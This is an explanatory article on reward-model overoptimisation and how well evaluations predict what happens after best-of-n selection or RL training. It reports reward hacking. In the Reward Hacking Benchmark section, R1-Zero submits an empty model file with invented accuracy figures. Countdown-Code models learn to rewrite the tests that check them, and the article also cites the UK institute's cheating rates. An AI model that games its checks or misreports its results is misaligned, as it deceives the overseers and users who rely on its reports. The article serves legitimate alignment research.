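# Evaluating a model where an optimiser will push it

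## What changes when a model is optimised after it has been evaluated?

Developers evaluate a language model by giving it prompts and checking its answers. The result covers the kinds of answer the model tended to give at the time. Developers often then optimise the model, either by training it further to score well on an automatic measure of quality or by having it produce many answers and keeping the one that scores best. Both methods make some answers far more common and others far rarer, and the newly common ones may have hardly appeared in the evaluation. The quality measure may also be poorly tested on those answers, because developers usually test it on typical ones.

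### Policies, rewards and distance

For any prompt, a language model assigns a probability to every possible output. This makes it a *policy*, the reinforcement learning term for a rule that maps each situation to a probability distribution over actions. The *starting policy* is the model before the optimisation in question begins.

In reinforcement learning (RL), the model being trained, called the policy, produces outputs, a grader scores them, and the training algorithm updates the model's weights to make high-scoring outputs more likely. In RL from human feedback, the grader is a *reward model*, a second network that developers train on people's comparisons of pairs of outputs to predict which output people would prefer. In RL from verifiable rewards, the grader is an automatic check, such as a program that compares a mathematical answer with the known solution or runs code against tests.

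The *proxy reward* is the score that the optimisation raises. The *gold reward* is the quality that developers want, which experimenters usually represent with a stronger judge or a correct check hidden from the model. *Overoptimisation* occurs when further optimisation raises the proxy reward while the gold reward stalls or falls. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, distinguishes this from overfitting. An overfitted model does well on its training examples but badly on new examples of the same task, whereas an overoptimised model has really improved at a proxy that was the wrong target.

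*DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that when DeepSeek-AI trained a model against a learned reward for helpfulness, the reward kept rising while the model's results on competitive programming problems fell. The company therefore used preference-based rewards only in the last 400 of the 1,700 steps in that training stage.

*Reward hacking* means earning high proxy reward without doing the intended task. An *exploit* is a particular behaviour that does this through a flaw in the grading.

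Two more ideas describe how hard an optimiser has pushed. *KL divergence* measures how far a policy π has moved from a starting policy π₀:

D(π ‖ π₀) = Σ π(y) · ln( π(y) / π₀(y) ), summed over all outputs y.

The value is measured in nats. It is zero when the two policies are identical and grows large when π puts substantial probability on outputs that π₀ almost never produced. Many RL recipes subtract β times this value from the reward to keep the model close to where it started. *Best-of-n* is a simpler optimiser that does not change the weights. It draws n outputs, scores them all, and keeps the one with the highest proxy reward.

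### One worthless output in a thousand

A starting policy might produce one worthless output for every 999 good ones. The reward model might score the good outputs correctly but rank the worthless one above them all.

This reward model looks excellent on ordinary samples, scoring 99.9% of outputs correctly. If a tester checks how often it scores the better output in a random pair higher, it errs only when the pair contains a worthless output, about 0.2% of the time. A tester who reads 200 random outputs has an 82% chance of never seeing the flaw.

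If the model is then used to select the best of n outputs, the selected output is worthless whenever at least one of the n is, which has probability 1 − 0.999ⁿ. That is 1% for n = 10, 9.5% for n = 100, 63% for n = 1,000 and over 99% for n = 5,000. A tester who draws 1,000 random outputs has the same 63% chance of including a worthless one, but it lowers the average quality by only about a thousandth, whereas best-of-n gives that output to the user.

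Training with a KL penalty leads to the same result. The policy that maximises reward minus β times the KL divergence from the starting policy gives each output its starting probability multiplied by e^(reward/β), rescaled so that the probabilities sum to one. Suppose that all good outputs score alike and the worthless one scores higher by a margin m. The odds of the worthless output, initially 1 to 999, then grow by a factor of e^(m/β). The trained policy produces it 2% of the time when m = 3β and 96% of the time when m = 10β. A developer can cause this change by reducing β by a factor of a little over three, with the same reward model and starting policy. Even a policy that produces only the worthless output has a KL divergence of just ln 1,000, or 6.9 nats, from the starting policy.

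An RL run also draws far more samples than any tester reads. For R1-Zero, a model that DeepSeek-AI trained by RL alone, *DeepSeek-R1* reports 16 outputs for each of 32 questions at every step, over 10,400 steps. That makes about 5.3 million outputs, so a flaw that stayed at one in 1,000 would appear over 5,000 times. The algorithm, group relative policy optimisation, subtracts the mean score of the 16 outputs from each score and divides by their standard deviation. If 15 good outputs tie and one worthless output scores higher, the worthless one gets a normalised score of √15, about 3.9, however small its lead. The other 15 get slightly negative scores, and the update makes them less likely.

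Real flaws are messier than this one. They vary with the prompt, and many of them do not outrank every good answer.

### Two siblings on identical tasks

*Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) measured how often 13 models take illegitimate shortcuts when they work as agents. Each model gets a written task, a command shell, a Python interpreter, a folder of files and 15 minutes to finish. The four families of tasks are building a data pipeline, tracing faults through logs, speeding up a program, and reconstructing a dataset from fragments. Models do the steps singly or in chains where later steps need earlier results. Every task has both an honest solution and at least one available shortcut. The instructions do not mention monitoring.

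Thaman scores correctness and exploitation separately, so a run can be both correct and exploitative. A grader that the model can't access recomputes the right answer. Fixed rules are applied to the log of commands and file accesses to flag exploits, such as reading the grader's metadata, editing the verification code or forging an intermediate result. In one episode, R1-Zero had to train and evaluate a small classifier. It read the script that checks submissions, found that the script never loads the trained model, and submitted an empty model file with invented accuracy figures. Thaman audited 50 flagged and 50 unflagged runs by hand and found three wrong flags and no missed exploits.

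On these tasks, DeepSeek-V3 used an exploit in 0.6% of cases (95% confidence interval 0.1% to 2.6%) and its sibling R1-Zero did so in 13.9% (10.0% to 18.5%). R1-Zero's rate was higher in all four task families. V3's rates within single families are less reliable, though the overall gap is far too wide for this to matter. Thaman lists them as 0.4% to 0.8%, but the stated design gives fewer than 100 observations per family, so even one exploit would put the rate above 1%.

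Both models started from the same pretrained network, DeepSeek-V3-Base, and had the same tasks, tools and rules, so architecture and pretraining cannot explain the difference. Something in the later training does. Thaman claims no more than this and calls the comparison observational.

Comparing V3 with R1-Zero does not isolate the effect of RL, because both models went through it. DeepSeek-AI trained R1-Zero directly from V3-Base with RL on reasoning tasks, rewarding only correct answers and correct format. V3 went through supervised fine-tuning, in which a model imitates chosen example answers, and then through its own RL. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), that RL used both rule-based checks and a learned reward model, and some of the fine-tuning data came from an internal R1 model. V3-Base, R1-Zero's starting point, is not among the 13 models. RL may have taught R1-Zero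 to exploit, or V3's broader training may have removed a tendency that the base model already had, or both. Capability may also explain the difference, since R1-Zero's accuracy on a mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9% during its training.

Other companies' models show a similar pattern. Thaman found rates of 0.9% for OpenAI's GPT-4o and 11.8% for o3, whose training relied much more on RL for reasoning, though such pairs differ in even more ways than the related DeepSeek models. Newer models still cheat. In cyber-security tests by the UK's AI Security Institute, with 475 runs per model, GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs and Claude Opus 4.7 in 9.1%, according to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*. The institute attributes much of the variation to the details of training, "including alignment training, and not just raw capability", as quoted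 in The Decoder's *Every frontier AI model tested by Britain's safety institute tried to cheat*.

*Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) uses a cleaner design, following one model through training with a deliberately imperfect verifier and measuring both rewards along the way. Over a short RL run, the share of answers that the verifier accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Both shares moved in the same directions in all five repetitions. More than half of the accepted answers were already wrong at the start, so an evaluation of the starting policy would have easily exposed the flaw, but it would have given little indication of how far correctness would fall.

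In *Countdown-Code*, Khalifa, Khan and colleagues (2026) built a task that shows how a model can cheat very rarely before RL and still learn to cheat during it. The model must combine given numbers into a target number, and it can also edit the file that tests its answer. The proxy reward is for passing the test, and the gold reward is for solving the original puzzle. Two of eight off-the-shelf models learned to cheat when trained directly with RL. The researchers then took models that had not, and fine-tuned them on about 15,600 example solutions, 1.2% of which cheated, before applying RL. The models' cheating rates were near zero when RL began. By the end, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated 96% of the time with sampling randomness switched off, while Llama3.1-8B stayed near zero after the same fine-tuning.

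Even this design needs a starting model with no hidden history of similar training. *From Rebound to Remedy* (2026) uses two small models from late 2024 because most later model families have already been through RL with automatic checks, and that training could hide or strengthen the behaviour under study.

### The grader and the policy

An evaluation can test either the grader or the policy. Testers evaluate a grader by comparing its scores with the known quality of a set of outputs, and a policy by examining a sample of its outputs.

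Both results depend on which outputs the tester used. In the one-in-1,000 example, the reward model does not change, but it judges 99.9% of the starting policy's outputs correctly and only 37% of the outputs that best-of-1,000 selects. The first figure lacks *coverage*, which is the probability that the evaluation distribution gives to the outputs that the optimised policy will produce. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) describe the general pattern, in which strong optimisation drives a policy towards outputs that were scarce in the grader's training data, where superficial marks of quality dominate the score.

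People who test policies and people who test graders have mostly worked separately. Ulurmak and Kurban (2026), in *EvalSafetyGap*, treat benchmark scores and reward signals as related cases of one measurement problem, but warn that similar symptoms do not establish a common cause. The distinction still matters in practice, because an exploit rate depends on both the policy and the grading set-up. Thaman kept the models fixed and hardened the environment by putting the grader's files out of reach, making parsing stricter and verifying each step. The average exploit rate fell from 6.5% to 0.8%, while task success barely changed (83.2% against 82.8%). Making the tasks harder, with the same shortcuts available, raised the exploit rate for all 13 models. Claude Sonnet 4.5's rate rose from 0.0% to 1.8%, though this was too small to be significant for one model alone. A policy with no recorded exploits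 may therefore have been tested with a grader that was hard to exploit, or on tasks that were easy to do honestly.

### Four meanings of "predicts failure"

Researchers who say that an evaluation predicts failure may mean any of four things, and evidence for one is often irrelevant to the others.

1. Existence. The evaluation shows that a failure is there to be found. One worthless output with a top score settles this for the reward model in the example. It does not settle whether any optimiser will ever arrive there.

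2. Identity. The evaluation says which failure training will find. A grader may have hundreds of flaws, and training may settle on one. In the experiments of Khalifa and colleagues, the fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct cheated almost entirely by rewriting the test, whereas Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, which learned to cheat through RL alone, changed the target number to one it could reach. A tester who had listed both tricks in advance would have been right about existence and would still have had to guess which model would use which.

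3. Timing and size. The evaluation says when the failure will take hold, or how much damage it will do. The time at issue is usually the *onset*, the training step at which an exploit becomes dominant by some stated threshold. For best-of-n in the one-in-1,000 example the forecast is exact, because the flaw's frequency and its rank are both given. In a real system someone has to estimate them, and RL changes the frequency as it goes.

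4. Ranking. The evaluation puts candidate graders or training recipes in the right order, even if every absolute number is off. For a developer who must choose between two reward models this is enough, and it can fail when the evaluation is otherwise accurate. Let reward model A have the one-in-1,000 flaw, and let B wrongly give low scores to 5% of good outputs and make no other mistake. On ordinary samples A errs fifty times less often than B. Under best-of-1,000, A delivers a worthless output 63% of the time and B practically never does.

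## Why can a small average error become a large failure?

A model's average error can grow beyond what a tester measured when optimisation changes the mix of outputs. How far it can grow depends on how much more often the optimised policy produces each output than the test did.

### Regret

*Regret* is the gold reward that a policy gives up compared with the best policy available. If J(π) is the average gold reward of policy π's outputs and π* is the best policy, then

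Regret(π) = J(π*) − J(π).

*Pointwise or Pairwise* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) uses this definition, averaging over prompts as well as outputs. Suppose a good output in the one-in-1,000 example has a gold reward of 1 and a worthless one has 0. The starting policy then has a regret of 0.001, and best-of-1,000 has a regret of 0.63.

High regret can occur without overoptimisation, for example when a policy never improves on a mediocre start. Regret also depends on the choice of π*. *Is a Good Foundation Necessary for Efficient Reinforcement Learning?* (Foster, Mhammedi and Rohatgi, 2025) subtracts the KL penalty from both policies' rewards before comparing them. Its π* is therefore the policy with the highest reward after the penalty for distance from the starting policy, and it may have a lower gold reward than a policy further away.

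### From average error to regret

Let e(y) be the size of the reward model's error on output y, that is, the absolute difference between its proxy reward and its gold reward. Let μ be the evaluation distribution and π the optimised policy. The tester measures Σ μ(y)e(y), but the error that matters after optimisation is Σ π(y)e(y). Multiplying and dividing each term by μ(y) connects the two:

Σ π(y) e(y) = Σ μ(y) · [π(y)/μ(y)] · e(y).

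The ratio π(y)/μ(y) is the output's *importance weight*, also known as a density ratio. If C is the largest weight of any output, then replacing every weight with C can only increase the sum:

Σ π(y) e(y) ≤ C · Σ μ(y) e(y).

This is the coverage bound. It requires μ to give some probability to everything that π produces, as otherwise C is infinite.

Getting from error to regret takes one more step. Write Ĵ for average proxy reward and split the regret into three parts:

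J(π*) − J(π) = [J(π*) − Ĵ(π*)] + [Ĵ(π*) − Ĵ(π)] + [Ĵ(π) − J(π)].

If the optimiser has succeeded, π earns at least as much proxy reward as π*, so the middle bracket is zero or negative. The first bracket is positive when the reward model underrates the outputs of the best policy, π*, and the third is positive when it overrates the outputs that optimisation favoured. Regret is therefore at most the average error under π* plus the average error under π, and the coverage bound applies to each.

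In the one-in-1,000 example, suppose the reward model's error is 1 on the worthless output and practically 0 on the rest, so the average error is 0.001. A policy that produces only the worthless output gives it an importance weight of 1,000, so the bound on the policy's average error is 1,000 × 0.001 = 1. Rewards here run from 0 to 1, so the bound equals the largest possible error and excludes nothing. It is still tight, because the policy's average error is 1.

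The bound is informative for weaker optimisation. Best-of-n cannot make any output more than n times as likely as it was before selection, so the average error is at most 1% for n = 10 and 10% for n = 100. The true figures are 1.0% and 9.5%.

*Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* (Huang, Block and colleagues, 2025) uses a version of this bound for mean squared error. The average error under π is at most the square root of the product of two quantities, the mean squared error under μ and the importance weight averaged over π's outputs. This average can be much smaller than the maximum weight, because a very large weight adds little to it if π rarely produces that output.

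They also prove that no method can do much better in the worst case. For any procedure that picks outputs using only samples from the starting policy, their probabilities and the reward model's scores, there is a task where its regret against a good policy with average weight C is at least a quarter of √(C × mean squared error). With C = 1,000 and a mean squared error of 0.001, the regret is at least 0.25.

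The C in this result is calculated for the good policy, not the optimised one. An optimiser can avoid overrated outputs by staying close to the starting policy, but it then misses good outputs that the starting policy rarely produces. The result describes the worst-case task, so a particular reward model with the same error may do no harm.

### What a KL penalty buys

KL-penalised training multiplies starting probabilities by e^(reward/β) and then rescales them, so if proxy rewards span a range R, no importance weight can exceed e^(R/β). For R = 1, this limit is about 2.7 when β = 1 and about 22,000 when β = 0.1.

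Dandapanthula, Sadhuka and colleagues (2026), in *How to post-train on a surrogate*, prove a bound on regret for this kind of training. They write β for the inverse of the KL coefficient. With β as the coefficient itself, their result is

regret ≤ (1/2β) · C · Var(gold reward − proxy reward),

where regret includes the KL penalty, as in Foster and colleagues' definition. The variance is over the evaluation distribution. It appears instead of the average error because adding the same constant to every score does not change the trained policy. C is now the largest importance weight for any policy trained on a blend of the proxy and gold rewards.

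Together, the two limits show when a low test error still allows high regret. Suppose both rewards lie between 0 and 1, the tester samples from the starting policy, and the developer wants a guarantee that regret will not exceed 0.1. The standard deviation of the reward model's error can then be as high as 0.27 if β = 1, but must be below about 0.001 if β = 0.1. For any fixed β, a low enough error gives this guarantee, but the highest error allowed falls exponentially as 1/β rises.

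Without a penalty, no single level of average error is safe for every starting policy. A flaw on an output with starting probability δ adds at most δ to the average error, and δ can be arbitrarily small. If that output has the highest proxy reward, a fully optimised policy still produces only that output. Tiny values of δ are common for long texts. For example, a particular 100-token answer has a probability of 10⁻¹⁰⁰ if the model gives each token a one-in-ten chance.

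Huang and colleagues cite an earlier proof that the KL-penalised policy can miss the best achievable guarantee whatever the value of β. They use a χ² penalty instead, which directly penalises the average importance weight. Under this penalty, an output's probability rises linearly rather than exponentially with its reward, so a few overrated outputs cannot dominate the policy as easily. These bounds also assume that rewards have a limited range, and heavy-tailed errors are harder to contain.

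### A hundred flaws instead of one

Dandapanthula and colleagues construct a small example that shows why finding a flaw may not be enough to fix it. The example has one good output and K bad ones. The starting policy produces bad outputs with total probability ε, split equally among them, and the proxy reward scores every bad output above the good one by the same margin. The developer collects correct labels for n outputs and replaces the proxy reward with the gold reward only on those outputs.

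With ε = 0.001 and K = 100, each bad output has a starting probability of one in 100,000. If the developer finds and corrects 99 of them and the margin is 15β, the trained policy produces the remaining one 97% of the time. Finding all 100 by random sampling takes about 519,000 outputs on average.

Sampling from a better distribution takes far fewer labels. Dandapanthula and colleagues prove that the number needed grows as K log K with the best choice of distribution, but as (K log K)/ε when sampling from the starting policy, which in this case is about a thousand times as many. The correction rule also needs more labels than necessary because it corrects each bad output separately, whereas a retrained reward model might generalise from the first few.

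Their recommended distribution, the *envelope*, weights each output in proportion to the highest probability it would have under any reward function reasonably close to the current proxy. They tested it on trivia questions where a simulated user had stated a wrong belief, using a judge that rewarded agreement with the user. The policy, Qwen3.8-27B, could give only the correct answer or the user's, so the researchers could calculate the trained policy exactly. Optimising against the judge raised the share of wrong answers from 3.1% to 37.7%. The share was still above 33% after 256 labels on samples from the starting policy, but fell to 2.1% after 256 labels on envelope samples.

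A more realistic experiment trained Qwen3-4B to write clinical notes from transcripts of consultations. The judge scored notes on completeness, so it overrated those with invented vital signs. The researchers labelled eight notes and had another model rewrite the judge's instructions based on the labels. During training, the share of outputs with three or more invented vital signs rose from 1.6% to 19.8% when the eight notes were typical, but fell to 1.0% when they were envelope notes. A language model stood in for the physician in judging quality, so the result depends partly on that model's reliability.

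The envelope is less practical for looking ahead because its formula uses the probabilities of the policy already optimised against the flawed judge. In the clinical experiment, the researchers also drew their samples from that policy, so they had to run the risky optimisation once, if only as a trial, to learn where to look.

### Comparing reward functions directly

Another approach is to measure how far a learned reward function is from the gold one, without training a policy. Most of this work comes from robotics and games, where a reward function scores transitions, in which an agent in state s takes action a and arrives in state s′.

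Subtracting one set of scores from the other doesn't show how differently two reward functions rank policies. *STARC* (Skalse, Motwani and colleagues, 2023) points out that multiplying a reward function by a large positive constant can change the scores by an arbitrary amount without changing the ranking. A tiny reward function and its negative give almost the same scores but rank policies in opposite orders. Another harmless change, *potential shaping*, adds γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) to each reward, where Φ is any function of the state and γ is the discount on future rewards. Over a whole episode these additions cancel, apart from a term that depends only on the starting state, so the best policies stay the same.

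*Quantifying Differences in Reward Functions* (Gleave, Dennis and colleagues, 2020) proposed a distance that ignores such changes, Equivalent-Policy Invariant Comparison (EPIC). The evaluator first removes potential shaping by adjusting each reward with average rewards for transitions out of s, out of s′ and overall. The evaluator then calculates the correlation ρ between the two adjusted reward functions over a chosen *coverage distribution* of transitions. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), from 0 for equivalent rewards to 1 for opposite ones.

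EPIC guarantees that the regret from optimising the wrong reward function is at most 16K‖R‖(1 − γ)⁻¹ times the distance, where ‖R‖ measures the size of the gold reward function. K, again the importance weight, must be large enough that K times the coverage distribution exceeds the probability of every transition that either reward function's best policy makes. A uniform coverage distribution keeps K finite in a finite environment, but K may be as large as the number of possible transitions.

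Gleave and colleagues built a reward function called Mirage to break EPIC, their method for measuring the distance between reward functions. In PointMaze, a simulated task, an agent must get round a wall to reach a goal. Mirage matches the gold reward except near one remote spot, where it gives more reward than the goal does. On data from random actions, Mirage was 0.017 from the gold reward, closer than a reward function learned by regression, at 0.036. But policies trained on Mirage earned −30.4 in gold reward, while those trained on the learned reward earned −5.5, close to the −5.2 from training on the gold reward. On data from an expert, Mirage's distance was even more misleading, at 0.00005, because experts don't go near the remote spot. The distance was large, at 0.397, only on data from a mixture of the expert and random policies, which often got round the wall and then wandered.

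Wulfe, Ellis and colleagues (2022) argue in *Dynamics-Aware Comparison of Learned Reward Functions* that coverage can also be too wide, and that EPIC's already is. To remove shaping, EPIC pairs states at random, including pairs that no action connects, so a household robot might appear to teleport across a room. A learned reward function was never trained on such transitions, so its scores there are arbitrary and distort the comparison. Their alternative, Dynamics-Aware Reward Distance (DARD), draws next states from a model of how the environment behaves.

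On a simulated robot arm, a reward function learned from preferences had a smaller EPIC distance from the gold reward than one learned by regression (0.165 against 0.182, on data from random actions). Yet training on the preference-learned reward gave a return of 32.8, against 82.3 for the regression-learned one. DARD distances ranked the two correctly, at 0.064 for the preference-learned reward and 0.050 for the other. DARD's absolute values are harder to use, because in a second environment, where an agent dodges bouncing balls, a preference-learned reward had a larger distance of 0.110 but the policy trained on it did slightly better than one trained on the gold reward.

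DARD loses EPIC's robustness to changes in the environment, and Skalse and colleagues note that it has no regret bound. Their family of distances, STARC, gives both upper and lower bounds on worst-case regret, and the upper bound covers every pair of policies, not only optimal ones. STARC also requires knowledge of how the environment behaves. *Reward Distance Comparisons Under Transition Sparsity* (2025) notes that computing EPIC exactly requires every transition, which is feasible only in small environments.

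All these distances need a gold reward function, or a trusted substitute, that can score whatever transitions the evaluator chooses. Choosing those transitions is even harder for language models. No string is physically impossible for a model to write, so DARD's way of narrowing the search has no direct equivalent, and the evaluator has to judge which strings training is likely to reach.

### Errors that training ignores, and errors that help

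The bounds above treat every error as potentially harmful. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) instead follows how probability moves during training by *policy gradient*, the family of methods that includes the group relative algorithm used for R1-Zero. It shows that some errors have almost no effect and others speed up learning.

Their policy gives each output a number, its logit, and the softmax function converts the logits into probabilities. In the simplest case, where outputs share no features, Proposition 1 reduces to

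rate of change of the logit of y = π(y) · (proxy reward of y − average proxy reward).

An output's score raises its own logit only if it is above the current average score. The average never falls during this idealised training, so an output that starts below it stays below it. An error that leaves an output below the average is therefore usually benign, unless that output was the best one. When outputs share features, each also moves the logits of similar outputs, so a low-scoring output can rise because it resembles a high-scoring one.

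The factor π(y) means that rare outputs push themselves up slowly. Proposition 2 turns this into a guarantee. Suppose that the proxy and gold rewards differ only on a set of outputs, by at most Δ. Compare a policy trained on the proxy reward with one trained on the gold reward from the same start. Up to training time T, the probabilities that the two policies give to any group of outputs differ by at most ε, provided that the erroneous set has a starting probability of at most

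2ε / (Δ · e^(10B²T)),

where B is the length of the longest feature vector. Training time here is roughly the learning rate times the number of steps.

The threshold shrinks exponentially with training time. With Δ = 2, B = 1 and ε = 0.01, it is 1 in 100 at T = 0, less than 1 in 2 million at T = 1 and about 1 in 50 billion at T = 2. However rare a flaw is, the guarantee in Proposition 2 no longer covers it if training lasts long enough. This is consistent with the coverage bound, which concerns where optimisation ends up, not how long it takes.

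However, the difference can stay small long after the threshold that guarantees it. Suppose a model has two possible outputs. The good one has a proxy reward and a gold reward of 0. The worthless one has a proxy reward of 1, a gold reward of −1 and a starting probability of one in 1,000. Proposition 2 guarantees a difference of at most 0.01 until T = 0.23, but solving the equation exactly shows that the difference stays below 0.01 until about T = 455. The worthless output becomes more likely than the good one at about T = 506, or at about T = 500,000 if its starting probability is one in a million.

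Theorem 1 shows that some errors in the proxy reward can help training. Suppose there is an excellent output, a mediocre one and many bad ones, and the mediocre output starts out much more likely than the excellent one. Training on the gold reward first makes the mediocre output more likely, because its higher probability outweighs its smaller advantage. The policy becomes almost certain to produce it, the gradient nearly vanishes, and the excellent output becomes even rarer than it was at the start. If the proxy reward wrongly gives the mediocre output the lowest score, the policy avoids getting stuck this way. Shang and colleagues prove that this can save an arbitrarily large amount of training time if the excellent output starts out rare enough.

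The proof guarantees only a modest speed-up from the erroneous reward. If the excellent output starts with probability p, training takes time at least on the order of p^(−14/13) with the correct reward and at most on the order of p⁻¹ with the erroneous one. As p shrinks, the difference between these bounds grows without limit, but their ratio grows only as p^(−1/13).

The same trap can make it harmful to give a bad output a middling proxy reward, because training can stall there even though that output never outscores the best one. Shang and colleagues saw a related effect when they trained Qwen3-1.7B to follow two instructions at once. If the model already followed one instruction much more often, giving half marks for each could lead it to learn only the easier one, while rewarding it only for following both let it learn both. There were exceptions, including cases where only half marks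 worked.

The theory assumes a single prompt, exact gradients and a policy whose features stay fixed. Theorem 1 also assumes that outputs share no features. Assuming a single prompt and unshared features probably makes rare errors look safer than they are. A language model that learns to rewrite a test on one task can use the same trick on thousands of others, so training on many prompts may reinforce the same behaviour. Rare cheating spread widely in one of the Countdown-Code models. Shang and colleagues also use their categories to build a harm-aware version of ranking accuracy. Its usefulness depends on how well it predicts real training results.

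### High-scoring, wrong and reachable

Large failures come from errors on outputs that get undeservedly high scores and that the optimiser can reach. Average error on typical samples measures only how wrong the scores are, weighted by how common each output was before optimisation.

The effect of a scoring error depends on how other outputs score. Under policy gradient, an output must score above the policy's current average to become more likely, and that average rises during training. A flawed output that would have become common early in training may score below the average by the time the policy first samples it. Reward model B from the earlier comparison gives low scores to 5% of good outputs, which is harmless because many equally good outputs keep their high scores. The same error rate would be harmful if that 5% included all the excellent outputs.

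How often a scoring flaw leads to a bad output depends on the optimiser as well as the flaw. If a worthless output has the top score and a starting probability of one in a million, best-of-1,000 sampling returns it 0.1% of the time. A KL-penalised policy, with penalty weight β, produces it 2% of the time if it outscores the good outputs by 10β, and 99.8% of the time if it outscores them by 20β. A tester therefore can't call this flaw harmless without knowing which optimiser the developer will use and how strongly it will optimise.

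## Do scores on fixed benchmarks predict the result of training?

Developers often choose a reward model by its score on a fixed benchmark, which uses the same prompts and outputs for every reward model. Computing the score involves no policy or optimiser. Several research groups have tested whether the score still predicts the result of optimisation. They optimised policies against many reward models and compared the results with the scores.

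### Ranking accuracy

The usual score is *ranking accuracy*. Each benchmark item has a prompt, a preferred output y⁺ and one or more worse outputs y⁻. The reward model scores every output separately, and the item counts as correct if the preferred output scores highest:

accuracy = share of items where r(y⁺) > the highest r(y⁻).

Random guessing scores 50% when each item has one worse output and 25% when it has three. Shang and colleagues note that the measure is popular partly because it requires only people's choices between outputs, not gold scores.

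Accuracy would be enough if the errors of reward models were simple noise. Wen, Lou and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation*, consider a proxy reward that equals the gold reward plus independent noise, both normally distributed. Each extra unit of proxy reward then brings, on average, d units of gold reward, where

d = variance of gold reward / (variance of gold reward + variance of noise).

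In this case d depends only on the accuracy A on random pairs, and equals sin²(180° × (A − ½)). It is 0.10 at 60% accuracy, 0.50 at 75% and 0.90 at 90%. A less accurate reward model makes optimisation less efficient, but the gold reward still never falls as the proxy reward rises.

The reward model with the one-in-1,000 flaw violates this assumption. It ranks 99.8% of random pairs correctly, which would make d almost exactly 1, but it gives its highest scores to the rare responses it misjudges, so best-of-n selects them whenever they appear among the samples.

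### Ten reward models, each taking a turn as gold

Wen and colleagues tested how much accuracy reveals in practice. They trained ten reward models from Llama-3-8B-Instruct on preference data, flipping a different share of the labels at random for each. Every model served in turn as the gold reward, with the other nine as proxies, which gave 90 pairs. They measured each proxy's accuracy on RewardBench, an early and widely used benchmark, and then optimised Llama-3-8B-Instruct against it. The optimiser was either best-of-n or proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a common policy gradient algorithm, with no KL penalty. For each policy π they calculated the share of the possible improvement that the proxy delivered,

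(J(π) − J(π₀)) / (J(π*) − J(π₀)),

where J is average gold reward and π* is a policy optimised in the same way against the gold reward itself.

The rank correlation between accuracy and this share was 0.75 for best-of-n and 0.61 for PPO. Policies trained on equally accurate proxies could still get very different results. With one gold model, best-of-n selection against the proxies rarely lowered the gold reward, however large n became. With another, the gold reward eventually fell for nearly every proxy, which simple noise cannot explain.

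These conditions probably make accuracy seem a better predictor of the result of training than it usually is. All ten reward models share an architecture and differ mainly in random label noise, so their errors should be unusually close to the simple case of random error. Separately developed reward models also have systematic errors, such as scoring long answers too highly.

Wen and colleagues also varied the test set. Drawing the test outputs from the model they were about to optimise did not reliably help. The correlation fell to 0.64 for best-of-n and rose to 0.65 for PPO. The quality of the outputs mattered more. The most informative pairs for best-of-n compared a middling output with a poor one, while those for PPO compared one of the best outputs with a middling one. This fits the coverage argument, because PPO without a penalty moves the policy further, towards outputs that the starting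 policy rarely produces.

Ranking more outputs per prompt also helped. With five outputs instead of two, the correlation for accuracy rose from 0.64 to 0.66 for best-of-n and from 0.64 to 0.67 for PPO. A rank coefficient computed over all five did slightly better, at 0.68 and 0.69. These gains are about as large as the spread between repeated estimates. For a fixed total number of outputs, adding outputs per prompt generally helped more than adding prompts. But ranking five outputs takes more comparisons than ranking two. When Wen and colleagues fixed the number of comparisons and simulated imperfect annotators, the benefit for best-of-n soon shrank if that number was small, and there was no significant benefit for PPO.

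### Benchmarks built to track training

In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, Frick, Li and colleagues (2024) ran full RL from human feedback with different reward models and had people on a large crowdsourcing platform compare the resulting language models. Out of 12 metrics in 12 domains, they then looked for the measurements that take little compute and best tracked those votes. The resulting benchmark, Preference Proxy Evaluations (PPE), combines human preferences from Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare the answers of two models, with correct and incorrect answers to five standard tests, including mathematics and programming. Human votes are a better stand-in for gold reward than the learned judges used in most such studies, but a benchmark fitted to one set of training runs needs to be checked on another.

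*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) provides such a check along with a new benchmark. The benchmark has 1,865 prompts in six domains, including factuality, mathematics and safety. About 70% of the prompts are unpublished questions from real users, so they do not overlap with the tests that researchers later use to evaluate the trained policy. In most domains, the reward model must pick the one correct output from four.

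The benchmark predicts best-of-n results well. Malik and colleagues used one language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, to write 16 answers to each question in seven standard tests, and had 113 reward models choose among them. The correlation between a reward model's benchmark score and the average quality of its choices was 0.87. They deliberately used a mediocre language model because stronger ones got most of their 16 answers right, so the reward models' choices made too little difference.

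They then trained the same Tulu model by PPO with 17 reward models. The starting policy averaged 54.1 on nine tests.

| Reward models | RewardBench 2 | Best-of-16 | After PPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nine built on Tulu models, trained on matching prompts | 49.8–68.7 | 48.0–53.8 | 59.5–60.7 |
| Three built on Tulu, trained on flipped preferences | 6.1–42.0 | 20.8–49.8 | 38.0–56.4 |
| Two built on Tulu, trained on other prompts | 65.6–66.7 | 49.2–50.0 | 57.0–58.5 |
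| Three built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 69.4–72.9 | 54.7–56.4 | 54.5–56.4 |

The three Llama-based reward models had the highest benchmark scores and made the best choices among 16 answers, yet the policies trained on them barely improved. Llama Instruct and Tulu are both fine-tuned from the same base network, so even this small difference between models was associated with much less improvement. Among the nine matched reward models, benchmark scores varied by 19 points with no visible effect on the result of PPO.

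Across all 17 reward models, the correlation between benchmark and PPO results, calculated from the published scores, is 0.72. It is −0.72 without the three models that Malik and colleagues spoiled on purpose. For the same 14 models, the correlation between benchmark and best-of-16 results is still 0.66. The benchmark can therefore be used to separate broken reward models from working ones, but among the working ones, higher benchmark scores tended to go with worse PPO results.

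Malik and colleagues found the same difference between best-of-n and PPO on other benchmarks. The Llama-based reward model with the worst PPO result of the 14 had the highest score on the correctness part of PPE. The PPO figures come from the best checkpoint of each reward model's runs, so a policy that improved and later collapsed would still score well.

### Accurate scores that barely differ

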